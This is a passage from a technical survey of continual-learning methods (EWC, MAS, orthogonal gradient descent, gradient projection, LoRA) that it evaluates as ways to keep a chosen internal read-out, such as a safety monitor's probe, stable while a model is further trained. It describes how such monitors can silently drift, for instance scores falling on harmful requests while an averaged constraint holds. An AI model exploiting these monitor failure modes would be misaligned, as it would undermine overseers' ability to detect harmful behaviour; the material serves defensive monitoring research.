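$F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would change the network's predicted probabilities a lot, and it needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training already computes. The full matrix for a billion weights would have $10^{18}$ entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal, as if the weights had independent effects. Finally, an adjustable strength $\lambda$ replaces $N_A$, which gives the loss for training on B:

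$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

The method has to store two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance.

### Protecting the loss is not protecting a representation

This derivation concerns only the loss on task A, which can stay the same when a representation changes if later weights compensate. For example, let $h = wx$ and $y = ah$, with $a = w = 1$. Doubling $w$ and halving $a$ doubles $h$ but leaves $y$, and therefore the exact loss on A, unchanged. EWC penalizes this change only because its diagonal approximation ignores the compensation. If A's answers don't depend on a concept, the weights that serve only that concept have zero importance, so EWC lets them change without penalty.

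A large $\lambda$ may still keep representations stable in practice, and strong consolidation nearly froze them in one experiment on a ResNet-18 image network. But this protects the chosen representation only by making most of the network hard to change.

Another drawback of tying importance to the loss is that the examples the network has learned best contribute little to the importances. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) analyses this problem. Many implementations use the *empirical Fisher*, which considers only the correct label of each example. If the network gives that label probability $p$, the example's contribution to the importances of the weights behind that label's score is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.0001 at $p = 0.99$. The exact Fisher averages over the labels the network might predict.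 With two classes, its factor is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, still small but about a hundred times larger.

The way the Fisher information is computed affects accuracy. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, split into five two-class tasks. Final accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 84.9% with the exact Fisher. Computing the exact Fisher from only 500 examples per task still gave 84.6%. The best $\lambda$ can also differ by orders of magnitude between ways of computing the Fisher, so a value copied from another paper may be badly wrong.

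To address this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the network's output scores when computing importances, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient. They trained an image classifier on 50 classes and then on ten further batches of five classes. Final accuracy on all 100 classes was 5.8% with EWC and 58.9% with the correction. Part of this gap may come from the baseline, because Liu and Chang used PyCIL, a software library that van de Ven criticises for squaring gradients only after adding them up over a batch. The correction does not always help. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) reports that it had lower accuracy than plain EWC on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects (56.9% against 59.8%), but did much better on an image segmentation task. Wiest's own version divides each example's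 contribution by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output, and it beat EWC on ImageNet-R by 2.0 percentage points in a held-out test.

### Aiming the penalty at a read-out

A read-out has no loss of its own, but Wiest's derivation of the EWC penalty works for any differentiable number computed from the network. Let $r(x)$ be the read-out's value on a reference input $x$, let $\delta = \theta - \theta^*$ be the change in the weights, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of $r(x)$ with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta^*$. For small changes, the read-out moves by about $g(x)^\top \delta$. Averaging the squared movement over the reference inputs gives

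$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta r)^2\big] \approx \delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\, g(x)^\top\big]\, \delta .$$

Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix in the middle gives a penalty of the same form as EWC's, with importances

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right].$$

This needs no labels, and the importances don't vanish when the network becomes confident. If $r$ is a probe at layer 16 of a transformer, every weight above layer 16 has zero importance, and the penalty restricts the weights below it in proportion to their effect on the probe. This is a soft version of freezing everything upstream, and like freezing, it doesn't prevent the later layers from changing so that they stop using the representation.

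*Memory Aware Synapses*, by Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), comes close to this. The method, MAS, measures how sensitive the network's output $f(x)$ is to each weight, using the average size of the gradient of $\lVert f(x) \rVert^2$. It too needs no labels, so it can run on any inputs we want to protect. However, if the formula is applied directly to a read-out $r$, it becomes $\mathbb{E}\,|2r \cdot \partial r / \partial \theta_i|$, and inputs where $r = 0$ contribute nothing. A monitor that should return 0 for harmless requests would get no protection on them. Using the gradient of $r$ itself avoids this.

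Aljundi and colleagues also tested whether importances can protect one narrow ability and leave the network free to learn other things. They trained an image network on eight tasks, starting with flower recognition, and computed importances only from pictures of one species. After the last task, forgetting was 2% on that species and 8% on the flower data as a whole. Accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when the importances covered everything. Two other species gave similar results. The test measured classification accuracy, not activations, but it suggests that protecting less leaves more room for learning.

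*Synaptic intelligence*, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), instead computes importances while the network learns the old task. At every step it multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the loss. It adds up these products and reverses the sign to estimate how much that weight's movement has reduced the loss, then divides the total by the squared distance the weight has moved. Because the method needs a record of the training run, it is hard to apply to a representation that somebody finds only after training. Aljundi and colleagues point out that if the record starts from a pretrained network, weights that the new task uses without changing much will seem unimportant.

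These measures are more alike than their origins suggest. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) argues that MAS and synaptic intelligence both approximate the square root of the Fisher information, though synaptic intelligence does so because of a bias in how it is computed. In *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, Kutalev (2022) found correlations above 0.75 between all three measures in every layer on permuted MNIST. *Fishers for Free* (2025) saves computation by reusing the running average of squared gradients that many optimisers already keep. This average did slightly better than the Fisher, and both clearly beat treating all weights as equally important. But the average reflects the training loss, so it cannot measure how important each weight is to a chosen read-out.

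### Two weights and two reference inputs

The smallest useful case has a read-out $r = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with weights starting at $(1, 0)$. The reference inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.2)$, and the read-out returns 1 for both. Its sensitivity to $w_1$ is $x_1$ and its sensitivity to $w_2$ is $x_2$, so the importances are

$$F_1 = \frac{1^2 + 1^2}{2} = 1, \qquad F_2 = \frac{0^2 + 0.2^2}{2} = 0.02 .$$

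Let the new task pull both weights toward 3, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 - 3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2 - 3)^2$, which is 6.5 at the start. Adding the penalty and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{3 + \lambda}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{3}{1 + 0.02\lambda}.$$

The table shows where training settles. Its last row uses the full matrix in place of the diagonal.

| Penalty | Final weights | Read-out on (1, 0) | Read-out on (1, 0.2) | New-task loss |
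|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 3 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 10$ | (1.18, 2.5) | 1.18 | 1.68 | 1.78 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 100$ | (1.02, 1.0) | 1.02 | 1.22 | 3.96 |
| Diagonal, $\lambda = 600$ | (1.00, 0.23) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 5.83 |
| Full matrix, $\lambda = 100$ | (0.88, 1.39) | 0.88 | 1.16 | 3.53 |

At $\lambda = 10$ the penalty keeps $w_1$ fairly close to its old value, but $w_2$ has so little importance that it moves most of the way to 3, which causes most of the drift on $(1, 0.2)$. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 reduces the drift but more than doubles the remaining loss on the new task. Reducing the drift to 0.05 takes a $\lambda$ of about 600, which prevents nearly all the learning. The drift can be much larger on inputs outside the reference set. At $\lambda = 100$, the read-out on $(0, 1)$ rises from 0 to 1.0.

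MAS would spread the protection more evenly. The average absolute sensitivities are 1 and 0.1. Using these as importances with $\lambda = 10$, $w_2$ stops at 1.5, the read-out on $(1, 0.2)$ is 1.48, and the new-task loss is 2.78. This reduces the drift, but the network learns less of the new task, much as it does with a higher $\lambda$.

The example is more constrained than a real network because its two reference inputs are enough to determine its two weights, so it cannot learn without some drift. A large network has far more weights than reference inputs, so a good penalty could leave the weights free to change in many directions.

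Very strong penalties also make training unstable. Under the penalty alone, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies a weight's displacement by $1 - \eta\lambda F_i$, so the displacement grows at every step if $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds 2. This probably explains why Loke and colleagues sometimes saw training diverge when $\lambda$ was too high. Their main experiments used a $\lambda$ of 10,000 or 20,000.

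### What the diagonal and the local approximation miss

In the table, at $\lambda = 100$, the full matrix gives a lower new-task loss than the diagonal and a lower mean squared drift (0.020 against 0.024). The full matrix accounts for how lowering $w_1$ can partly offset a rise in $w_2$, whereas the diagonal penalises each change separately.

The opposite error is more dangerous for a read-out, because many small changes can add up. Suppose 10,000 weights each have a sensitivity of 0.01, and training moves each of them by 0.01 in the direction that raises $r$. The read-out rises by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. The full penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} \times 1$, but the diagonal penalty is only $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} \times 0.0001$. If the movements had random signs, their effects on $r$ would mostly cancel and the diagonal penalty would be about right. But a new task that benefits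 from a change in $r$ pushes all the weights in the harmful direction together.

The distribution of importances in real networks makes this a practical concern. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) reports a long-tailed distribution in an image network, with only about one weight in a thousand reaching the cap set on importance. Storing the full matrix is not feasible. As one compromise for image-generating diffusion models, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes keeping a single direction in weight space together with all its cross terms.

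The penalty is also a local approximation, computed at $\theta^*$ and then held fixed. For example, a unit that outputs $\max(0, wx - 1)$ with $w = 0.5$ is off at the reference input $x = 1$, so its gradient is zero and $w$ has zero importance. If training moves $w$ to 3, the unit outputs 2 at the same input, but the penalty on this change is zero for any $\lambda$. Wiest adds that a single average can hide sensitivity that matters only for a small subset of inputs. If a weight matters for only one of a thousand reference inputs, for example, averaging divides its importance by a thousand.

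Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of such errors in their own agent when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on the game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher values did help identify which weights mattered. But noise restricted to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher values, did just as much damage as the noise concentrated on low values. The researchers concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

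### Repeated rounds of training

When developers update a model many times, they must choose which past weights the penalty pulls toward. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added a separate penalty for each task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár showed that this counts early tasks more than once. The weights after task B were already pulled toward task A's solution, so a penalty centred on them includes A's influence. A second penalty centred on A's own weights adds that influence again. The consistent Bayesian version keeps one penalty, centred on the latest weights, with importances summed over all past tasks.

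That correction is right for balancing evidence from many tasks but wrong for a designated representation, which should keep its original values however much new evidence arrives. In the two-weight example at $\lambda = 100$, the read-out on $(1, 0.2)$ is 1.22 after the first round of training. Repeating the training leaves it at 1.22 if the penalty keeps its original centre, but raises it to 1.37 if the developer first re-centres the same penalty on the new weights.

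Summed importances also use up the network's capacity to learn. If each of $k$ past tasks adds $\lambda F_i = 1$ to a weight's stiffness, and the new task pulls with a stiffness of 1, the weight moves $1/(1+k)$ of the way to the new task's optimum, which is half after one past task and an eleventh after ten. *NORACL* (2026) derives a similar pattern: under EWC, the share of new information that a fixed-size network can store falls as a power law in the number of tasks. Someone who protects only one representation can avoid this by keeping a single penalty and never adding to it.

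### Language models

EWC has worked on language models with a few billion weights, although these tests measured the models' abilities, not their representations. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained all the weights of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Lithuanian web text. They computed each weight's importance from MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, and tried six values of $\lambda$ from 0 to $10^{12}$.

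Without a penalty, scores dropped sharply, and often even the Lithuanian scores ended below where they had started. With EWC, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five of them. The web text contained little mathematics, and the model lost much of its mathematical ability unless $\lambda$ was above about $10^6$. When $\lambda$ was above about $10^{11}$, the model barely changed. A wide range of settings let the model learn while keeping its earlier abilities, but the gain in capability was modest. One of the seven benchmarks was MMLU, which was also used to calculate the importances.

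Protection is weaker when a model learns several different tasks in turn. Liu and Chang trained ViLT, a model that handles images and text together, on four tasks. With plain EWC, accuracy on the first task, answering questions about pictures, fell from 67.9% to 18.7%. With their corrected importances, it fell from 67.7% to 33.6%. Accuracy on each new task was almost the same with either version, but even with the correction the model lost about half its accuracy on the first task.

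Wiest tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TRACE, a sequence of varied language tasks. The average final score was 0.576 with ordinary training and 0.597 with EWC. A variant that gives more weight to examples whose gradients differ from those already seen reached 0.627 and cut average forgetting from 0.076 under EWC to 0.005. These figures come from the best configuration of each method. Wiest also ran a stricter test on a slightly different set of tasks, with settings chosen on separate validation data. In that test, dividing out the size of the loss gradient made little difference for the language model, although it had helped on images.

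## Orthogonal gradients: updates that leave chosen inputs alone

An EWC penalty discourages harmful changes but doesn't rule them out, so a strong enough gradient from new data can still move the designated representation. Orthogonal-gradient methods remove the part of every update that would change the network's output on chosen inputs. They account for the combined effect of all the weights, so they also block combinations of thousands of small weight changes that EWC's diagonal penalty misses.

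### Storing the gradients of predictions

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. Suppose a network with weights $w$ computes an output $f(x; w)$ for an input $x$, and training changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$. The output then changes by about $\nabla f(x; w) \cdot \delta$, where the gradient $\nabla f$ lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to this gradient, the output for $x$ stays the same to a first approximation.

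After a network has learned task A, orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) computes this gradient for a sample of A's examples. The resulting vectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ usually overlap, so OGD makes them perpendicular with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its components along the earlier ones:

$$v_i = u_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{v_j \cdot v_j}\, v_j .$$

When the network trains on task B, OGD replaces each loss gradient $g$ with

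$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g \cdot v_i}{v_i \cdot v_i}\, v_i .$$

Gram-Schmidt matters because subtracting overlapping components would remove too much of the update. If two stored gradients were identical, subtracting the component along each would reverse that part of the update instead of removing it. A small enough step along the negative projected gradient, $-\tilde g$, still reduces the new task's loss unless $\tilde g$ is zero, because $g \cdot \tilde g = \lVert \tilde g \rVert^2$.

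OGD stores gradients of the network's raw output scores, not of its loss, so examples the network has learned well keep the influence they would lose in EWC. A ten-class classifier has ten scores per example, but Farajtabar and colleagues found that storing only the gradient of the correct class's score worked slightly better than the alternatives.

"Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning" tests OGD on sequences of five tasks made from MNIST digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and 200 stored gradients per task. One of the baselines, A-GEM, stores old examples and alters a step only when it would raise the average loss on a sample of them. The table shows accuracy on the first task after training on all five.

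| Tasks | Ordinary training | EWC | A-GEM | OGD | All tasks trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels shuffled differently in each task | 60.6% | 64.5% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 93.2% |
| Digits rotated by 0° to 40° | 62.9% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Two digits per task, separate output layers | 88.2% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% |

OGD's accuracy on the fifth task was always within one percentage point of that of ordinary training, so the projection interfered little with new learning. But the tasks were small and similar, and with rotations of more than 90°, the network forgot a great deal under every method.

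Storage is the main obstacle to using OGD on larger networks, because each stored gradient has one entry per weight. The MNIST network has about 90,000 weights, so one gradient has over a hundred times as many entries as the 784-pixel image it protects. For a language model with 7 billion weights, 200 gradients would contain 1.4 trillion numbers. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the memory and the computation per update both grow as $N \times d$, where $N$ is the number of stored gradients and $d$ is the number of weights. *FOGO* (2026) describes these requirements as prohibitive for large models.

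### Protecting the inputs to each layer

A version that needs less memory uses the structure of a linear layer $h = Wx$. If $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $G = e x^\top$, whose rows are all multiples of the input $x$. This version therefore only needs to store directions in the layer's input space, which is far smaller than the space of all weights.

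Let the columns of $X$ be the protected inputs to the layer. Their outputs stay fixed if the total change in the weights satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$. Let $M$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the columns of $X$, so that $M M^\top X = X$. Replacing each gradient $G_t$ with $G_t(I - M M^\top)$ gives

$$\Delta W X = -\eta \sum_t G_t (I - M M^\top) X = -\eta \sum_t G_t (X - X) = 0 .$$

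Unlike OGD's first-order argument, this holds for steps of any size, because the layer's output is linear in its own weights. But the final update must satisfy the condition, not just the gradient. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, which can undo an earlier projection, and weight decay also shrinks $W$ along protected inputs. Applying the optimiser and weight decay first, then projecting the resulting update, avoids both problems.

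In the two-dimensional example, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and the read-out $r$ is the first coordinate of $h$. Without protection, training added

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and turned $W$ into a rotation. If $(1, 0)$ is the protected input, the projection sets the first column of this update to zero, so

$$W + \Delta W (I - M M^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

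The read-out on $(1, 0)$ stays at exactly 1. On $(1, 1)$ it rises from 1 to 1.8, because the second column is free to change.

Suppose an earlier layer is also training, and the reference example now arrives as $(0.9, 0.3)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The projection still protects the vector $(1, 0)$, but the example no longer produces it, so the read-out becomes $0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 1.14$. The old $W$ would have returned 0.9 for this input, and the free second column adds the remaining 0.24.

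Applying the constraint to every earlier layer as well solves this problem. The first layer receives the raw input, which doesn't change, so its output stays the same if it is protected. The second layer then receives the same input as before, so its output stays the same too, and so on up to the designated representation. For a probe at layer 16 of a transformer, a developer would have to constrain every weight matrix in the first 16 layers at every token of the reference inputs, and freeze the embeddings, biases and normalisation weights. Unlike freezing those layers entirely, this protects the representation only on the reference inputs, but it lets the layers keep learning from other inputs.

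Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) built a practical version in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task, they run a sample of its data through the network, collect the inputs to each layer, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the inputs' squared length. They store only these directions in the memory. In the first layer of their MNIST network, the threshold was 95% of the squared length. The remaining 5% corresponds to a component about 22% as long as a typical input ($\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$), which the projection doesn't protect. A higher threshold reduces forgetting but leaves less room for new learning.

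On ten shuffled-pixel tasks, gradient projection memory reached an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for OGD and 90.0% for EWC, and used about 400 times less memory than OGD. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes, it reached 72.5% with essentially no forgetting, while training on all ten tasks together reached 79.6%. Since forgetting was negligible, the network must have learned each task less well than it would have in joint training. The constraint probably explains part of this gap, and the rest may arise because each task in joint training can benefit from the others' data.

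### What the theory guarantees

The strongest results for OGD concern models whose output is a linear function of their weights, so the gradient of a prediction does not change as the weights change. In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) prove that OGD, trained on a sequence of linear regression problems, converges to a solution that is optimal for every problem so far, provided some setting of the weights solves all of them.

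If the tasks conflict, OGD preserves what the network learned on the first. Suppose task A requires $w_1 = 1$ and task B requires $w_1 = 2$. Every gradient that would help with B lies along the protected direction, so OGD removes it and $w_1$ stays at 1. Peng and colleagues treat this as a failure because a continual learner should make progress on both tasks, but it is the right behaviour for protecting a designated representation.

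Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) extend the guarantee to extremely wide networks in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*. As a network's width grows toward infinity, its weights need to move so little during training that its output behaves like

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0),$$

where $w_0$ are the initial weights. This is the *neural-tangent-kernel* regime. The gradient $\nabla f(x; w_0)$ stays constant, and OGD leaves the output unchanged on every old training example whose gradient it has stored. Protecting all the old examples in this way takes unlimited memory. In practical networks that were not wide enough, the gradients did change, and Abbana Bennani and colleagues found that this made OGD forget more.

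A small nonlinear model shows how stored gradients become outdated as the weights change. Let the read-out be $r = aw$, with both weights starting at 1. The gradient is then $(1, 1)$, so OGD allows movement along $(1, -1)$. After a move of size $s$, the read-out is $(1 + s)(1 - s) = 1 - s^2$, which is 0.99 at $s = 0.1$, 0.75 at $s = 0.5$ and 0 at $s = 1$. The weights that keep $r$ at 1 lie on the curve $aw = 1$, but OGD moves along the tangent to that curve at the starting point.

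Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) study how far a network can move before this matters in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*. They use the same kind of quadratic approximation as EWC, in which a weight change $\Delta$ raises an old task's loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top H \Delta,$$

where $H$ again holds the second derivatives. The loss stays the same if $\Delta$ lies only in directions where it is flat. They prove that OGD meets this condition, but the approximation is valid only if training on each task ends near a minimum of its loss and the solutions to successive tasks lie close together. Gradient projection memory doesn't need the solutions to be close. Their proof for it covers networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and assumes that $H$ has no terms linking different layers. When the memory spans the protected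 inputs exactly, the layer-by-layer argument above reaches the same conclusion without either assumption.

Experiments on rotated digits agree with the theory. With a learning rate of 0.01, ordinary training moved the weights an average distance of 8.2 from the old solution. OGD forgot about as much as ordinary training at this rate, while gradient projection memory forgot little. With a rate of 0.00001, the distance was 1.2, and the two projection methods performed about equally well. A low learning rate therefore makes OGD's approximation accurate, but it also limits how much the network can learn in a given number of steps. So OGD is a poor choice for protecting a representation through a large gain in capability, which is likely to move the weights far.

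Recomputing the stored gradients every few hundred steps would help. Farajtabar and colleagues could not do this because old data is unavailable in their setting once a new task begins, but someone protecting a designated representation can keep the reference inputs. In the example $r = aw$, recomputing the gradients frequently would keep the weights close to the curve, though each step would still add a small error. Each recomputation requires an extra backward pass per reference input.

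### How much room remains for new learning

If a layer has $d$ inputs and the memory holds $k$ independent directions, $d - k$ directions remain for learning. For example, in a layer of width 4,096 with 1,000 protected directions, every output unit can still learn along 3,096 directions. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the layer can't change.

Dissimilar tasks use up this room quickly. After Saha and colleagues trained a network on five unrelated image datasets in turn, including photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the memory blocked 78% of the gradient space. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model adapted to eight commonsense tasks and then to tool use. Afterwards, about 25% of the input directions remained free in the attention layers, and 23% and 33% in the two kinds of feed-forward matrix.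 The model could therefore keep learning, but protecting whole capabilities had used up most of the space.

The number of free directions can also be misleading, because new data may have little content along them. Take a new input $x$ and write $P = I - M M^\top$ for the projection. One step on this input changes its output by

$$-\eta\, e\, x^\top P x = -\eta\, \lVert P x \rVert^2\, e,$$

so only the part of $x$ outside the protected span contributes to learning. In the example with $(1, 0)$ protected, the new input $(1, 0.2)$ has a free part of squared length 0.04 out of a total of 1.04. The layer learns from it 26 times more slowly than it would without protection.

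Longer training can make up for the slow learning, but it has side effects. To raise the read-out on $(1, 0.2)$ by 1, the top-right weight has to rise by 5. The read-out on $(0, 1)$ then rises from 0 to 5. When new inputs resemble protected ones, telling them apart takes large weight changes, which can disturb unprotected inputs. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) observe in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* that orthogonal projection works poorly or fails when the input spaces of different tasks overlap substantially. This is a serious problem for a designated concept that new tasks also use, because those tasks' inputs will overlap with the reference inputs almost by definition.

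### Projection in pretrained models

*Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adapts projection to a pretrained vision transformer. Its method, CoSO, first removes from each gradient the directions that mattered for earlier tasks. To save memory, it then keeps only the strongest remaining directions (50 in the ImageNet-R tests), runs Adam on this smaller version, and converts the result back into a weight update. CoSO keeps recomputing the strongest directions, so many low-rank steps can add up to a high-rank change, which a single LoRA adapter can't represent. Throughout each task it also maintains a compressed summary of the gradients, which it later uses to choose the directions to protect.

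Cheng and colleagues compared CoSO with six methods that train adapters or learned prompts. The table gives final accuracy over all classes. The last column comes from a separate set of runs, in which the full method scored 82.4%, 80.7% and 78.3% on the three versions of ImageNet-R.

| Test | CoSO | Best of the other methods | CoSO without projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 5 tasks | 82.1% | 79.7% | 79.4% |
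| ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | 81.1% | 77.9% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R, 20 tasks | 78.2% | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 88.8% | 88.1% | not tested |
| DomainNet, 5 tasks | 74.3% | 73.2% | not tested |

Projection added 3 percentage points with five tasks and 8.5 with twenty, so it mattered more as the sequence grew longer.

These accuracy results are good, but they don't show that the activations stayed fixed. Cheng and colleagues state that CoSO satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$, but the projection in their paper, $G - M M^\top G$, multiplies the gradient on the left, where it acts on the layer's outputs. That gives $M^\top \Delta W = 0$ instead. Suppose the old input was $(1, 0)$ and the old loss gradient at the output was $(0, 1)$. Then $M = (0, 1)^\top$, and the projection blocks changes to the second row of $W$ but not the first. Later training can change the top-left weight, which changes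 the layer's output for the input that was supposed to be protected. Protecting inputs requires multiplying on the right, as gradient projection memory does.

*Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent tests on language models. Muon is an optimiser that makes each matrix update about equally strong in all its directions. This adjustment can undo a projection, so Lu and colleagues search for an update that satisfies both requirements. They run one or two rounds of correction per step, so the update meets the projection constraint only approximately.

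Llama 2 7B Chat reached a final average score of 49.4% when trained with Muon-OGD on TRACE, which Wiest also used. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 23.0%, and O-LoRA, which keeps the adapters for different tasks roughly perpendicular, gave 41.3%. Training on all the tasks together gave 52.3%. On a sequence of 15 text classification and comprehension tasks, the smaller T5-Large model reached 72.0% with Muon-OGD, 45.1% with EWC and 7.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

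When models learned coding, then mathematics, then medicine, the results depended on the model. With the projection, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 32.9% on coding both just after learning it and after the other two subjects, while its score under ordinary fine-tuning fell from 31.1% to 19.1%. The protected model also finished with a higher mathematics score, 69.8% against 62.8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, coding fell from 18.4% to 14.9% even with the projection, about the same as the final 15.0% under ordinary fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues also found that correcting too aggressively reduced learning on the current task.

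Muon-OGD takes its protected directions from the singular vectors of the model's weight matrices rather than from chosen inputs. *Fora* (2026) argues that these directions show where the weights are large, which may not be where a given capability's activations lie. For example, if $W$ were diagonal with entries 10 and 1, its leading direction would be the first coordinate, and protecting that direction would leave a concept carried by the second coordinate unprotected. *Fora* instead derives its projection from the activations that a capability produces, which is also the natural choice for a designated representation.

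### Protecting one read-out

All these methods try to preserve whole tasks, but a single read-out needs far fewer constraints. Consider a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and thus 16.8 million weights, and take 1,000 independent reference inputs. Fixing the whole output on these inputs imposes $1{,}000 \times 4{,}096$ constraints, about 24% of the number of weights. Fixing only the read-out $v \cdot h$ requires

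$$v^\top \Delta W X = 0,$$

which is 1,000 constraints, or 0.006%. If $v$ has length 1, replacing the gradient $G$ with $G - v v^\top G M M^\top$ satisfies them. Fixing the read-out for every possible input to the layer would take $v^\top \Delta W = 0$, which is 4,096 constraints and still only 0.02%.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting only the read-out on $(1, 0)$ fixes just the top-left weight of $W$ instead of the whole first column.

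*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) likewise argues that one set of forbidden input directions for a whole layer is too coarse when the outputs pass through ReLU units. Changing a unit's weights doesn't affect the output on an old input as long as the unit stays off for that input, so the paper gives each unit its own projection. But like EWC, a method based on derivatives misses changes that switch a unit on. In a repair test on a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with some of its weights removed, a correction based on which units were active did worse than no repair. A one-sided penalty limited this problem.

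The advantage of protecting only a read-out is harder to extend to earlier layers. The condition $v^\top \Delta W X = 0$ assumes that the inputs $X$ stay fixed. Ensuring this exactly means protecting the full output of every layer below, which gives up the advantage in those layers. Another option is to apply OGD to the read-out itself, storing the gradient of $r$ with respect to all the upstream weights. This rules out only one update direction per reference input, so with 1,000 reference inputs and billions of weights, nearly all of the network stays free to learn. But the method is a first-order approximation that becomes less accurate as the weights change, and each stored direction needs one number per upstream weight.

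Averaging the 1,000 gradients into one would reduce storage but protect only the average read-out. If the reference inputs contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a monitor's scores could fall by 1 on the harmful ones and rise by 1 on the harmless ones without violating the constraint.

Some read-outs, such as the value function of an agent that keeps learning, have to work throughout training. Hess and colleagues found that even when a network trains on all the old and new data together, its accuracy on the first task drops sharply at the start of each new task before recovering. Projection should in principle prevent such drops, because it restricts every step. Hess and colleagues tested this by combining replay with the projection used in A-GEM and its predecessor, but found no clear and consistent benefit. Those projections only stop the average loss on old examples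 from rising, so individual outputs and internal activations can still change. A constraint on the read-out itself would be stricter, and a developer could check it at every refresh by comparing the current scores on the reference inputs with the recorded ones.

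## Adapters: a frozen base with small trainable additions

Gradient projection restricts how a network's own weights may change. An adapter leaves those weights as they are and stores everything new in a small trainable addition, which a developer can later remove. The commonest adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} BA .$$

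$W_0$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times n$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can change in the output, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially computes exactly what it did without the addition.

For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 weights. LoRA at rank $r$ trains $8{,}192\,r$, which is 65,536 at rank 8 (0.4%) and 2,097,152 at rank 256 (12.5%). At rank 2,048, the adapter has as many weights as the matrix. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that each training pass at low ranks takes slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning.

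Removing the adapter restores every old activation exactly, provided the developer has kept a copy of $W_0$, but it also removes everything the network learned through the adapter. A system that needs both the old activations and the new abilities could process each text twice, with the adapter on to produce the answer and off to feed a monitor. This takes more computation, and because the monitor reads a network without the new abilities, it misses the same things as a probe on frozen layers.

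### Why a low rank does not protect a read-out

While the adapter is active, it adds $\Delta W x$ to the layer's output, so a fixed read-out $v$ changes by

$$v^\top \Delta W x = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,(v^\top B)(A x).$$

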